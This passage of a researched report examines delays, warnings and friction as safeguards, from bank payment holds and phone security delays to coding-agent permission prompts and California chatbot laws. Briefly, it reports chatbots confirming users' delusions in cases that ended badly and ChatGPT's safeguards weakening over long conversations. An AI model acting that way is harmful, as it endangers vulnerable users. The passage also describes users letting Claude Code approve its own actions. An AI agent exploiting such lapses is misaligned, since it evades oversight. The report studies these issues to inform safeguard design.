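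The results are hard to judge. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that British losses to this kind of fraud were £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22 per cent more than a year earlier. Holds have not brought the problem under control, but banks already had the power in the first half of 2025, so the rise can't show what difference it made. A useful test would compare similar payments that banks did and didn't hold, and count the customers who were grateful for the delay as well as those it harmed, such as people who lost a flat because their deposit arrived late. A simple before-and-after comparison is difficult because banks also had to start reimbursing many victims in the month the new power began, which gives them a stronger reason to be suspicious of payments.

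In January 2024 Apple introduced Stolen Device Protection, which delays some security changes on an iPhone. Some thieves had learned to watch a person type their passcode in a bar, steal the phone and use the code to change the owner's Apple account password within minutes. The owner was then locked out while the thief emptied their bank accounts. With the feature on, when the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone who wants to change the account password or the passcode has to pass a face or fingerprint scan, wait an hour and pass another scan. The hour gives the owner time to borrow a phone and mark theirs as lost.

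The delay rarely inconveniences the owner, because few people urgently need to change their password while they are out. By default it doesn't apply in familiar places, which is more convenient but leaves the owner without that protection if the threat is a violent partner at home. Owners can choose to have it apply everywhere. Police figures for stolen phones would be poor evidence of whether the delay works, because it protects the owner's account and savings rather than the phone itself.

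Google has applied the same idea to apps on Android phones. In a common scam, a caller posing as a bank employee frightens the victim into installing a fake security app that steals from them. As part of new rules that require app developers to verify their identity, Google designed a separate process for people who still want apps from unverified developers. The user turns on a setting meant for developers, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and then waits a day before confirming the choice. The restart cuts off any call or remote connection, and the delay gives the victim time to tell someone else about the call.

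Google's one-day wait applies once, not to each app, so an enthusiast who installs dozens of unusual programs waits only one day in total. Developers can also install an app from a computer without waiting. The wait is too new for there to be good evidence of its effect on fraud. Its weak point will be that a scammer can call back the next day, but the scammer will then need two successful calls instead of one.

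### When people have already decided

Waits are harder to justify for decisions that people have usually thought about for a long time. Since June 2008, South Korean couples who agree to divorce have had to wait three months if they have young children and one month if they don't. They then have to confirm that they still want to divorce. A court can shorten or waive the wait in urgent cases, such as domestic violence.

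Statistics Korea counted about 124,000 divorces in 2007, 117,000 in 2008 and 124,000 in 2009. The law may have only postponed some divorces from late 2008 to early 2009, which is a simpler explanation than the law working for a year and then stopping. The country had about 10,000 divorces a month, so delaying even some of them by one to three months could account for the whole fall of 7,000. Some couples may still have reconciled, but the national total would not show this if something else, such as the financial crisis, was leading other couples to divorce. Some courts had also been trying out shorter waits since 2005.

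Researchers have measured the burdens of a mandatory wait more carefully in studies of American abortion laws. Supporters of these laws believe that a woman should have time to reflect on a grave and irreversible decision, and many of them would count any fall in abortions as a benefit. Opponents believe that the laws burden women who have already made up their minds. Researchers can measure the delay, travel and expense without settling that dispute.

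In 2015 Tennessee began requiring an in-person counselling visit at least 48 hours before an abortion, so women had to make two trips instead of one. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, compared the state with others that did not change their laws. The share of abortions in the second trimester rose by more than half. The total number seemed to fall, but the evidence for that was less conclusive. They estimated that the requirement could cost some women over $900, including travel, lost wages and the higher price of a later procedure. The comparison covers years before 2022, when Tennessee banned nearly all abortions.

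Two days alone would not move so many women into the second trimester. The actual delay can be longer, because a clinic may have no free appointment on the third day and a woman may need to arrange more time off work, more childcare and another long drive. Even a short delay can push her past a deadline, such as a clinic's cutoff for abortion pills, so that she needs a different procedure or a different clinic. The economist Caitlin Myers studied waiting periods across many states and found the main effects in those that required two trips. The wait made much less difference where women could receive the counselling remotely, which suggests that the journey mattered more than the time to think.

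Roberts, Turok and colleagues (2016) followed women in Utah after the counselling visit that began the state's 72-hour wait. Those who had an abortion had it eight days after the visit, on average. Of the 309 women the researchers reached afterwards, 86 per cent had had the abortion and 8 per cent no longer wanted one. The study had no comparison group without a wait, so it can't show how many of the 8 per cent would have changed their minds anyway. It also doesn't settle how to weigh those women against the much larger number who waited and went ahead.

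People resent waiting even when the stakes are ordinary. In the United States, the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 (RESPA) made home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving details of their closing costs and completing the purchase. Sovern recounts that angry buyers mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers game and chanted "down with RESPA". Congress soon amended the law. The current rule requires three business days, and a buyer in a genuine financial emergency can waive the wait.

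### Default, urgency and length

What happens when the person does nothing differs a good deal between these rules.

| Rule | Length | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US doorstep sales | Three business days | The sale stands |
| EU distance and doorstep sales | Usually 14 days | The sale stands |
| UK payment hold | Up to four business days | The bank decides whether to send the money |
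| Apple's security delay | One hour | The password stays the same |
| Android apps from unverified developers | One day, once | The setting stays off |
| South Korean divorce by agreement | One or three months | The couple stays married |
| Tennessee abortion law of 2015 | 48 hours | No abortion takes place |

Because inertia is so strong, a safeguard works better when doing nothing leads to the safer result. For this reason, an American consumer group proposed in 1970 that a doorstep sale should lapse unless the buyer later wrote to approve it. Similarly, an AI assistant could deliver a delayed answer automatically in the morning, or only if the user returned and asked again. The second design would withhold the answer from more people who no longer cared about it, but also from some legitimate users who forgot to return or assumed that the assistant had refused. It therefore makes sense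 only for answers that could do serious harm.

Exemptions for urgency are common and reasonable. The FTC exempts emergency purchases, and the EU gives no right to withdraw from urgent repairs that the customer requested. But someone who pressures a victim into a decision can also pressure them to claim the exemption. One contractor told Sovern's team that they explained to customers how to waive their right to cancel so that work could start immediately. The South Korean law guards against this by having a court decide, but that takes time. If an assistant skipped its delay whenever a user typed "this is an emergency", users in a hurry would soon learn to type it. It would be better to exempt only the safe part of the answer, such as how to reach an ambulance.

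Lawmakers have mostly chosen the length of these periods by instinct. Sovern found little evidence for the American three-day period, and at least one federal cancellation right lasts only 30 minutes. Apple and Google had a clearer basis for their delays, because each could consider how long a thief or a caller keeps control. If a caller is pressing a chatbot user to hand over money or a password, an hour away from the caller might be enough. The suicidal crises and quarrels discussed earlier would need a longer delay.

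### Why an answer can't be returned

European law recognises that some purchases can't be undone. The European Parliament's *Exceptions to the withdrawal right* describes the sale of music, films and software as irreversible once downloading begins. Under the Directive's text on EUR-Lex, a customer who pays for a download loses the right to withdraw when it starts, provided that they agreed to this, acknowledged the loss and received a confirmation. Customers also have no right to return unsealed software or food that spoils quickly. American law has no such general exception for food, and in 2009 a fish seller complained to the FTC that customers could cancel and keep the fish, since it would be worthless by the time anyone collected it.

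An assistant's answer is harder to take back than any of these. When a customer withdraws from a digital service during the cooling-off period, they must stop using it, and the company can close their account. If an assistant gives a user a former partner's address, it could delete the message, but the user may have already copied it, photographed the screen or remembered it. A subscriber who cancels within 14 days may get some money back, but they keep everything they learned.

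An assistant can partly reverse a decision to help when the harm takes several steps. If a user needs six answers to complete a fraud, an assistant that becomes suspicious after the second can still withhold the other four. But if a single fact is dangerous, any delay has to come before the user reads it. The user can't examine the answer first, as a European shopper can examine a coat, so the wait gives them time to reconsider the request but no new information about the answer.

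## Warnings and added steps in software

A warning on a screen usually delays the user by only a few seconds, which is far too short to outlast a suicidal crisis or a quarrel. If it prevents harm, it must do so in another way, such as by interrupting a habit, reminding people of consequences they weren't thinking about, or making them feel watched. Software companies can test a warning by showing it to a random half of their users, which no state could easily do with a gun law. These experiments are the closest available evidence on slowing down an AI assistant, because the user is already at a screen and can leave with one click. However, many of them count clicks, which are only loosely related to harm.

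### Interrupting a habit

People often open apps without deciding to, and the phone app one sec is for users who want to stop. Whenever they tap an app they have marked as tempting, one sec makes them wait briefly, asks them to reflect and offers a way out. In a six-week field experiment with 280 users, people turned back 36 per cent of the time. An online experiment with 500 people then tested the parts separately. The offer to turn back had the strongest effect, while the message inviting reflection did little. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app* reports similar or stronger effects among 1,039 users followed for an average of 13 weeks.

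These users had installed the app because they wanted something to stop them, and those who still had it after 13 weeks were probably the ones it suited. Someone who asks an assistant for a former partner's address has not chosen to be stopped. Typing a request also takes more thought than tapping an icon, so there is less of a habit to interrupt.

Using an app less does not necessarily make people better off. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports on a randomised trial of Wellspent, which fills the screen with a prompt when users pass a time limit they have set. Wellspent users spent less time on the apps that troubled them most, but did not become more confident in their self-control. Their well-being over time did not differ significantly from the control group's, although they reported less stress at follow-up. There is still fairly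 little research on this kind of friction. The review *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse* found it in only five of 32 studies, compared with ten that used self-monitoring.

### Asking people to reconsider

Twitter, now called X, ran a much larger experiment on replies that an algorithm classed as offensive. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, enrolled 219,052 users when they first wrote such a reply. After pressing "Reply", half of them saw their reply again, with a question asking whether they wanted to review it and buttons to send, edit or delete it. The other half posted as usual. The researchers hoped to reach people who had written in the heat of the moment and would later regret it.

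Users revised 22 per cent of the prompted replies and cancelled 9 per cent. Over six weeks, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4 per cent fewer than the 6.2 in the other group. The two groups sent about the same number of replies overall, so the prompt did not make users stop taking part in conversations.

Most offensive replies never triggered a prompt, so the number sent fell by much less than 31 per cent, the share of people who changed or dropped a reply. People in the unprompted group sent about six offensive replies each, but only about two of those would have triggered a prompt, partly because Twitter limited prompts to two a day. A revised reply could also still be offensive.

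It's less clear that the prompt worked by cooling people down. If it had saved many users from regret, they should have deleted fewer posts afterwards, but they deleted just as many. Most of those deletions probably had nothing to do with insults, so they would hide a small drop. Simply seeing their own words may have reminded people that someone would read them.

Twitter also had an easier detection problem than an assistant would. In a sample of replies that would have triggered the prompt, human reviewers agreed that 95 per cent were toxic. Offensive replies are common and visible in the text, but future attackers are rare, so a detector for them will have far lower precision.

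### Warnings that suggest someone is watching

A warning can also work by making people think they might get caught. Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law in Tasmania, and colleagues have tested this in several randomised trials on a website they built. It looked like an ordinary bodybuilding site, and they advertised it on social media to young Australian men. The site carried an advert for pornography that supposedly showed women just over 18. The team used this legal material as a stand-in for sexual images of children, which they could not lawfully or ethically offer. The pornography site was also fake, and anyone who pressed "enter" on its landing page saw a maintenance notice.

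CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to crime prevention programmes, describes the first trial, published in 2021. Of the men who saw no warning, 73 per cent pressed "enter", compared with 48 per cent of those told that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. A message that police could trace users worked nearly as well. Warnings about harm to the women or to the viewer had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance.

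Every warned man had to get past an extra screen with its own exit button, so the interruption may explain part of the result. The weakest warning, which added the same screen, gives a rough estimate of that part. With it, 62 per cent still pressed "enter", 11 percentage points fewer than with no warning. The threat of arrest lowered the figure by another 14 points.

A later trial suggests that a warning can work without a threat. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, randomly assigned 474 men to no warning, a deterrent message or one of two messages about therapeutic help. Three-quarters of the unwarned men tried to enter the site, compared with 35 to 47 per cent of the others. The deterrent message was the most effective, but the offers of help also turned many men away. Those offers may also have made men think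 that someone had noticed what they were looking for.

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* tested warnings on a fake site that promised free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Sixty per cent of men who saw no warning tried to enter. A text warning that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18 reduced this to 43 per cent, and adding an animation of a man being arrested reduced it to 38 per cent.

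CrimeSolutions rates these warnings "Effective", meaning that they are likely to reduce access to illegal images. That rating goes beyond what the trials measured. The men had clicked on an advert for legal pornography or an image swap, and the researchers counted who pressed a button. They could not see whether a man who left then opened another site. The trials are good evidence only that a warning can turn someone away from a particular page.

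### Warnings on real searches

From February 2021, the British version of Pornhub showed a warning to people who searched for sexual images of children. From March 2022, a simple chatbot also offered them confidential help. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) examined 2.18 million sessions from one year in which users triggered at least one warning. In almost 82 per cent of those sessions, the user triggered only one.

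Later papers have described this as 82 per cent of users, but the figure counts sessions. Pornhub tracked sessions with a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, so someone who used private browsing could return as an apparently new visitor. The evaluation also had no data from before the warning, so nobody knows how many people would have searched only once anyway. Some of the search terms were ambiguous, and a user who typed one innocently would have had no reason to repeat it.

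The share of searches that triggered a warning fell from 0.101 per cent in July 2021, when users saw only the warning, to 0.080 per cent in July 2022, when they also saw the chatbot. When Pornhub switched the chatbot off in July 2023, the share was 0.088 per cent. The chatbot seems to have had a modest benefit, but Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the spring and summer of 2023.

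Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for more information, 490 visits to the support service's website and at least 68 calls or chats, or roughly one call or chat for every 41,000 appearances. Even so, the chatbot could be well worth using, since it inconvenienced each user very little and the people who called or chatted might otherwise have gone on to harm children.

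*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. In February 2025, Google replaced a warning that focused on how to report illegal images with one that stressed the consequences of looking for them and offered confidential help. The researchers compared about 697,000 sessions in nine countries that got the new warning with 372,000 in five countries that had no warning before or after the change. Using the difference-in-differences method from the gun studies, they found that the new warning reduced repeat searches within a session by 3.8 percentage points, and by 5.6 points when they included only European countries.

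This is the effect of improving a warning, so the effect of having one at all could be larger. The estimate may also be slightly off because police in Denmark arrested a former politician over illegal images in the fifth week. Many people in the comparison countries apparently searched for the story once and stopped, and in the data they look the same as people who were deterred. Google's warning also appears for some of these news searches, so it briefly delays people who only want to read about an arrest.

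Users clicked a link to help in only 0.73 per cent of sessions with the new warning. But independent records from five helplines showed that visits rose immediately after the change, by about 33 a day in Britain and six a day in Australia.

A warning can get people to look for help without reducing searches. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, a part of the internet that hides users' identities. Ahmia blocks sexual searches and shows a message about a self-help programme instead. On seven days, users saw either a neutral message or one of eight others, selected at random. About 12 per cent of neutral messages led to a click on a help link, compared with about 20 per cent for the most successful message, which said that searching for sexual images of children adds to the harm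 they suffer.

None of the messages measurably changed how often people searched for banned terms. Ó Ciardha's team suggest that earlier measures had already removed many of the searches that a warning could prevent, since such searches had fallen by 58 per cent between 2017 and 2024. The setting may also matter, because threats of police tracing are hard to believe on a network built to prevent tracing. They are easier to believe from an assistant that requires users to log in, because users know that the company can connect a request to their account.

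### Police adverts and recorded attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a gamer's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called "booters" sell such attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many buyers are young people who want to knock a rival out of a game. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency used Google adverts to warn people in the UK who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal.

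Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, measured the attacks themselves, using decoy machines that attackers mistook for useful equipment. They put UK and US attacks on a scale that started at 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the trend lines had slopes of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. While the adverts ran, the US slope increased to 6.8 but the UK slope fell to −0.1, almost flat. UK attacks began growing again in August, after the adverts had stopped.

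The timing is striking, but other events in Britain could also have deterred attackers. In December 2017 a court sentenced a British teenager for offences connected with a large booter, and attacks on UK targets fell by 20 per cent for three weeks. In April 2018 police in several countries shut down another booter, and 250 of its British users were due to receive visits or warnings. A visit from the police is a much stronger sign of being watched than an advert.

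Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested whether the result would hold elsewhere by evaluating seven similar campaigns in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. Five had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 per cent during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30 per cent during one of the two Dutch ones. With seven tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, there is about a 30 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if no campaign has any effect, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

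The campaigns may have had effects that do not show in the data. Researchers can see which country an attack hits but usually not where the buyer lives. In records from one booter, only 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, and the adverts could not have deterred buyers in other countries. Still, adverts alone probably do little.

Removing the service has had a clearer effect. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses used by booters and announced three arrests. Collier and colleagues found that attacks fell by about a third worldwide for ten weeks. This form of means restriction worked on people who would have ignored an advert, at least until new sellers appeared.

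Moneva and Leukfeldt also review experiments with warning banners on computers that hackers had broken into. The banners did not reduce the number of break-ins, though some seemed to shorten them. Many of the intruders may have been automated programs, which threats of punishment would not deter. An AI assistant would have the same difficulty if a program rather than a person sent it thousands of requests.

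### Which results measure harm

Only the Twitter and denial-of-service studies counted the harmful act itself.

| Safeguard | What researchers counted | Main result | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| one sec app | Attempts to open an app | Users turned back 36% of the time | Whether their lives improved |
| Twitter prompt | Offensive replies posted | 6.4% fewer | Insults the algorithm did not recognise |
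| Warnings on fake sites | Clicks on "enter" | 11 to 40 points fewer | Visits to other sites |
| Pornhub warning and chatbot | Repeat searches in a session | None in 82% of sessions | The same person returning, and a baseline |
| Google's new warning | Repeat searches in a session | 3.8 points fewer than with the old one | Searches elsewhere |
| Dark-web messages | Clicks on help, and banned searches | More clicks, no fewer searches | Whether people completed the programme |
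| Police adverts | Attacks on victims | Growth stopped in the UK, with mixed results elsewhere | Where the attackers lived |

The largest effects come from the fake sites, where leaving was easy and the researchers could not follow anyone who left. The effects on actual insults and attacks are smaller or less certain. A company that tested a delay in its assistant by counting abandoned requests would therefore probably overestimate the harm it had prevented. Some of the people who gave up would be legitimate users, and others would ask a different assistant.

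### Why repeated warnings stop working

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. In the Twitter experiment, users were most likely to revise or cancel a reply the first time they saw the prompt, and they increasingly sent replies unchanged as the prompts continued.

Katsaros and colleagues found that frequent and occasional offenders reacted in much the same way to their first prompt, but the frequent offenders became less responsive as they saw more prompts. This suggests that the people who received five prompts were not simply more determined to be rude. Users may also have become less responsive on Pornhub, where requests for information through the chatbot fell faster than the number of sessions in which it appeared.

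The best evidence on a larger scale comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past at most about a quarter of the warnings about malicious software or fake login pages, but Chrome users clicked past about 70 per cent of the warnings about problems with a site's security certificate.

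Those users were often being sensible. Certificate warnings frequently appeared because the owner of a harmless site had set it up badly, so people learned that nothing bad would happen if they continued. Warnings with low precision therefore waste people's time and train them to ignore the rare warning that matters.

People quickly become habituated to warnings. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner and found that activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply after the first viewing. It dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. In a later field experiment, people heeded fewer warnings on their phones over three weeks, but the decline was again smaller when the design varied.

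A better default also helps. In 2015 Felt and colleagues reported on a new certificate warning in Chrome that had a prominent button back to safety and a much less visible way to continue. The share of users who stayed away from the site rose by nearly 30 percentage points, although the new text did little to help them understand the danger. Many people did what was easiest, as they did under the cooling-off laws.

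### Permission requests in AI agents

A coding agent, which writes and runs software on a user's computer, may ask for permission before it changes a file or connects to the internet, perhaps dozens of times on a busy day. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who answers 50 a day will see one about every 20 working days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Users who read every request closely would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were fine, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. To measure attention, a company would have to add an occasional harmful request in a safe test and count how many users refused it.

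Many users eventually stop answering approval prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Instead of approving each step, they seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption can come too late to stop an action that deletes a folder in half a second.

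Another solution is to ask users for permission less often. In 2025 Anthropic added a "sandbox" to Claude Code, a closed area in which the agent can work freely without reaching the rest of the computer. In the company's own use, this cut permission requests by 84 per cent. The remaining requests are more likely to concern something important, so users have more reason to read them. By the same reasoning, delaying a few of an assistant's most dangerous answers would be better than adding a short pause to thousands of mildly suspicious ones.

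### Making AI answers slower or harder to get

Most experiments that add friction to AI answers aim to stop people from trusting wrong ones. In an influential early study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make meals healthier with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These participants were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who simply received the advice with an explanation.

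Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. These designs also most helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard. A company that chose its safeguards by customer satisfaction would probably drop the ones that worked.

More recent results are mixed. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people hard questions, first alone and then with advice from a language model. One group saw a disclaimer, another saw the uncertain parts of the advice highlighted, and a third saw reasoning without the final answer. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad, which matters because people who simply become more suspicious will also reject some correct answers.

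Friction on some topics can also affect how people use an assistant for others. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins and colleagues (2024) made people press an extra button to see a model's answers on some subjects. People chose to see fewer of those answers, but their behaviour also changed on subjects without the button. If an assistant delayed its answers to some medical questions, a user might conclude that it was slow or unwilling to discuss health and stop asking about an ordinary headache or a potentially serious lump.

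A delay can also change how people judge an answer. In an experiment presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, participants found slower chatbot replies more thoughtful. This fits older research on the "labor illusion". Buell and Norton (2011) found that people sometimes preferred a travel website that showed its search while they waited to one that gave identical results instantly. Participants took the wait as a sign of effort.

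Extra time can also make people more careful. Park and colleagues (2019) found that people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when it was slow, apparently because they used the time to think. But none of these studies involved people who wanted to cause harm or were in a crisis, and a frightened person is less likely to use the wait to assess the software calmly.

Extra trust could be dangerous if the delayed answer is wrong. Suppose someone in distress asks a medical question, and the assistant holds the answer for ten minutes while it runs a safety check. The user could easily assume that the assistant spent those minutes working on the answer, or that a doctor had approved it. A message such as "we're checking this" would strengthen that impression. The assistant should instead explain that it checked whether the request was safe to answer, and that nobody has checked whether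 the answer is right.

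## Pauses, reminders and time limits in AI conversations

A delay can apply to a whole conversation as well as to a single answer. In 2026 California's legislators considered a bill requiring chatbots to stop responding when a user seemed to be in crisis, but it failed. They did pass a law that limits how long minors can chat. Evidence for one measure does little to support the other, because the bill addressed intense emotional states that may pass within hours, while the law mostly addresses habits that build up over weeks.

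### The PAUSE Act

Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, in February 2026. It covered "companion chatbots", which California law defines as AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought ChatGPT and Gemini could qualify, as well as apps sold as artificial friends.

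Every step in the bill depended on a "credible crisis expression", a statement reasonably indicating that the user intends or wants to harm themselves or someone else. Companies would have had to judge the context instead of relying on keywords alone, so a student's complaint that chemistry homework was killing them should not have counted.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) reprints both versions of the bill. Under the February version, the chatbot would have responded to a first crisis statement by acknowledging the user's distress, encouraging them to seek human support, giving the details of 988 (the American suicide and crisis line) and mentioning that a pause might follow. If the user repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot would have stopped replying for 20 minutes. During that time, the screen would have shown ways to reach 988 and a message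 explaining that the pause was there to interrupt rumination (repeatedly going over the same distressing thoughts).

Pellerin replaced the fixed pause in April. In the new version, the chatbot would have warned the user after the first statement that a second one within 72 hours would stop the conversation until a human moderator reviewed it. After a second statement, the chatbot would have stopped immediately. The moderator would have read the statements in context, decided what to do under the company's published policy and recorded the reasons. The options included resuming the conversation, closing the account and notifying a suitable contact or the authorities.

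This amendment made the pause last until a reviewer had checked the conversation. A 20-minute pause ends on time whether or not anyone has read the conversation, so it relies on the user calming down or calling someone. A reviewer can notice a user who has done neither, but the user must wait until the company finishes its review. The April version set no maximum wait, so a company with two moderators on duty on New Year's Eve could have left someone without a reply until the following afternoon and still complied.

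The board, which licenses therapists, backed the bill but asked Pellerin's office to consider a time limit for the review. It also asked whether moderators would need training in suicide prevention and what evidence supported the 72-hour window. The bill died without further amendment.

People in distress often repeat themselves. Under the window, someone who mentioned suicide and explained what they meant two minutes later could have had the conversation paused immediately, while someone who mentioned it every Sunday would have received a warning each week but never a pause.

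AB 1988 met little resistance at first. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed it for nine minutes in April and approved it 14–0, and the bill reached the Senate on 21 May. The Senate's privacy committee then cancelled hearings on it three times in June at Pellerin's request. In *Legislative Update*, Helms (2026) told the licensing board on 23 July that the bill had died in that committee.

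### Whether a pause calms people down

The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved included a finding that, according to crisis counselling research, interrupting rumination and introducing timed pauses can make people less emotional and less impulsive. The bill cited no study. Its sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, instead wrote to the committee that timely intervention by a person can reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes. If that is right, it is a reason to connect users to a counsellor quickly, but it does not show that a pause with no one responding would help.

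Some evidence supports the sponsor's claim. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed more than a thousand suicidal callers to American crisis lines at the start and end of their calls, and found them significantly less suicidal by the end. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have improved anyway. They had also spent the time talking to someone rather than pausing.

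Interrupting rumination can help, but it matters what replaces it. Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow (1993) asked students to spend eight minutes thinking either about their own feelings or about neutral things, such as places and objects. Among students who were already moderately depressed, mood worsened in the first group and improved in the second. A user who stares at a message about emotional intensity for 20 minutes may be closer to the first group. The pause might work better if the screen suggested calling a friend or taking a walk, though the study didn't involve a chatbot or test a pause in a conversation.

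A 20-minute pause is also short. If elevated suicidal states last two hours on average, as in the rough model used earlier, the pause would outlast only about 15 per cent of them. It could still save someone who used the time to call 988.

The bill's message made less sense for threats against other people. A man who has twice written that he wants to hurt his former wife may not call a crisis counsellor, and his anger could easily last more than 20 minutes. The April version would have been much better, because a moderator could have seen that he had named a victim, and then alerted the police.

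The closest evidence about chatbots comes from cases that ended badly. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) list recurring features of these cases: the conversations were often emotionally intense, the chatbot tended to confirm delusions or other dangerous ideas, and nothing effectively interrupted the exchange or put the user in touch with a person who could help. They caution that such cases don't establish that companion chatbots generally cause extreme outcomes. The cases also can't show whether an interruption would have been enough without another person's help.

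### Break reminders and time limits for minors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an earlier California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes it as the first such law with protections specifically for minors. When a company knows that a user is under 18, the chatbot must show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The notice reminds the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, but the user can keep chatting.

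New York requires a notice for users of all ages at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that, but the notice only has to disclose that they are talking to a machine.

A first reminder at three hours comes far too late for a crisis. If suicidal states began with the conversation and lasted two hours on average, nearly four in five would end before the reminder appeared. A child who chats for two and a half hours every night would never see one. The reminder better suits a teenager who has lost track of time.

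SB 243 has a separate requirement for crises, which covers adults too. Companies must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) lists eight other states with similar approaches. From July 2027, companies must also tell California each year how many referrals they made. The count will be useful, but it can't show how many people contacted the crisis service or felt better afterwards.

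SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, is much stricter. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. By default, a child under 18 may use a companion chatbot for no more than one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. The chatbot also can't send notifications or draw on earlier conversations by default, although users aged 16 and over can reopen old chats.

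These limits have some gaps. The law doesn't set a minimum break between sessions, so a child could apparently start the second hour soon after the first. The daily total covers only the chatbots that one company controls, so a child who has used up two hours with one company can easily switch to another.

The limits could also cut off a helpful conversation. If a general-purpose assistant counts as a companion chatbot, a child who spends two hours getting help with a history essay could have no time left to talk if they need support that evening. The law makes no exception to the limits for a child in crisis, but it does require timely support with a referral to a crisis service. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a helpline. If notifying the parent would risk serious harm to the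 child, it must provide the helpline instead. A sensible company would keep the helpline available after a time limit is reached.

The late June version of the bill would have given companies 12 hours to notify a linked parent, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final law requires notice "as soon as practicable". The final wording is better for a crisis that lasts an hour or two, but harder to enforce.

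Some adults will face the limits too, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages has to apply them to everyone except users it actually knows to be adults.

Adam's Law may also leave companies with no duty to remind minors to take a break in the first half of 2027, unless another law covers that period. It deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, but the new duties don't begin until July. Companies must then provide "usage reminders", but the law sets no interval for them.

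Adam's Law doesn't explain why one hour and two hours are the right lengths. ITIF, a technology think tank, advises lawmakers not to regulate time limits. It would prefer that companies give parents easy tools for setting their own, because a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another. Adam's Law partly meets this objection, since parents can adjust the defaults, but that doesn't help a teenager who has good reason to use a chatbot for longer and whose parents never link an account.

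There is also little reason to expect that less time alone will make children happier. In the Wellspent trial described earlier, cutting down on social media did not significantly improve people's well-being, even though they had chosen their own limits. Children under Adam's Law will not have chosen theirs, so they will have more reason to look for a way around them. A one-hour limit may still protect children from a malfunctioning chatbot, even if it does not improve their mood. The law mentions limits on long conversations as one way to keep a chatbot's safety measures from degrading, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

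Courts may have to decide whether such limits violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The committee discusses *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court generally treated social media companies' decisions about what to show users as protected. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the protection might weaken when an AI system makes the decision with less human direction. No one chooses the words in a chatbot's replies, which helps California's case. But a time limit also restricts what a young person can read, and that could matter more to a court than whether the replies count as the company's speech.

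### What companies do already

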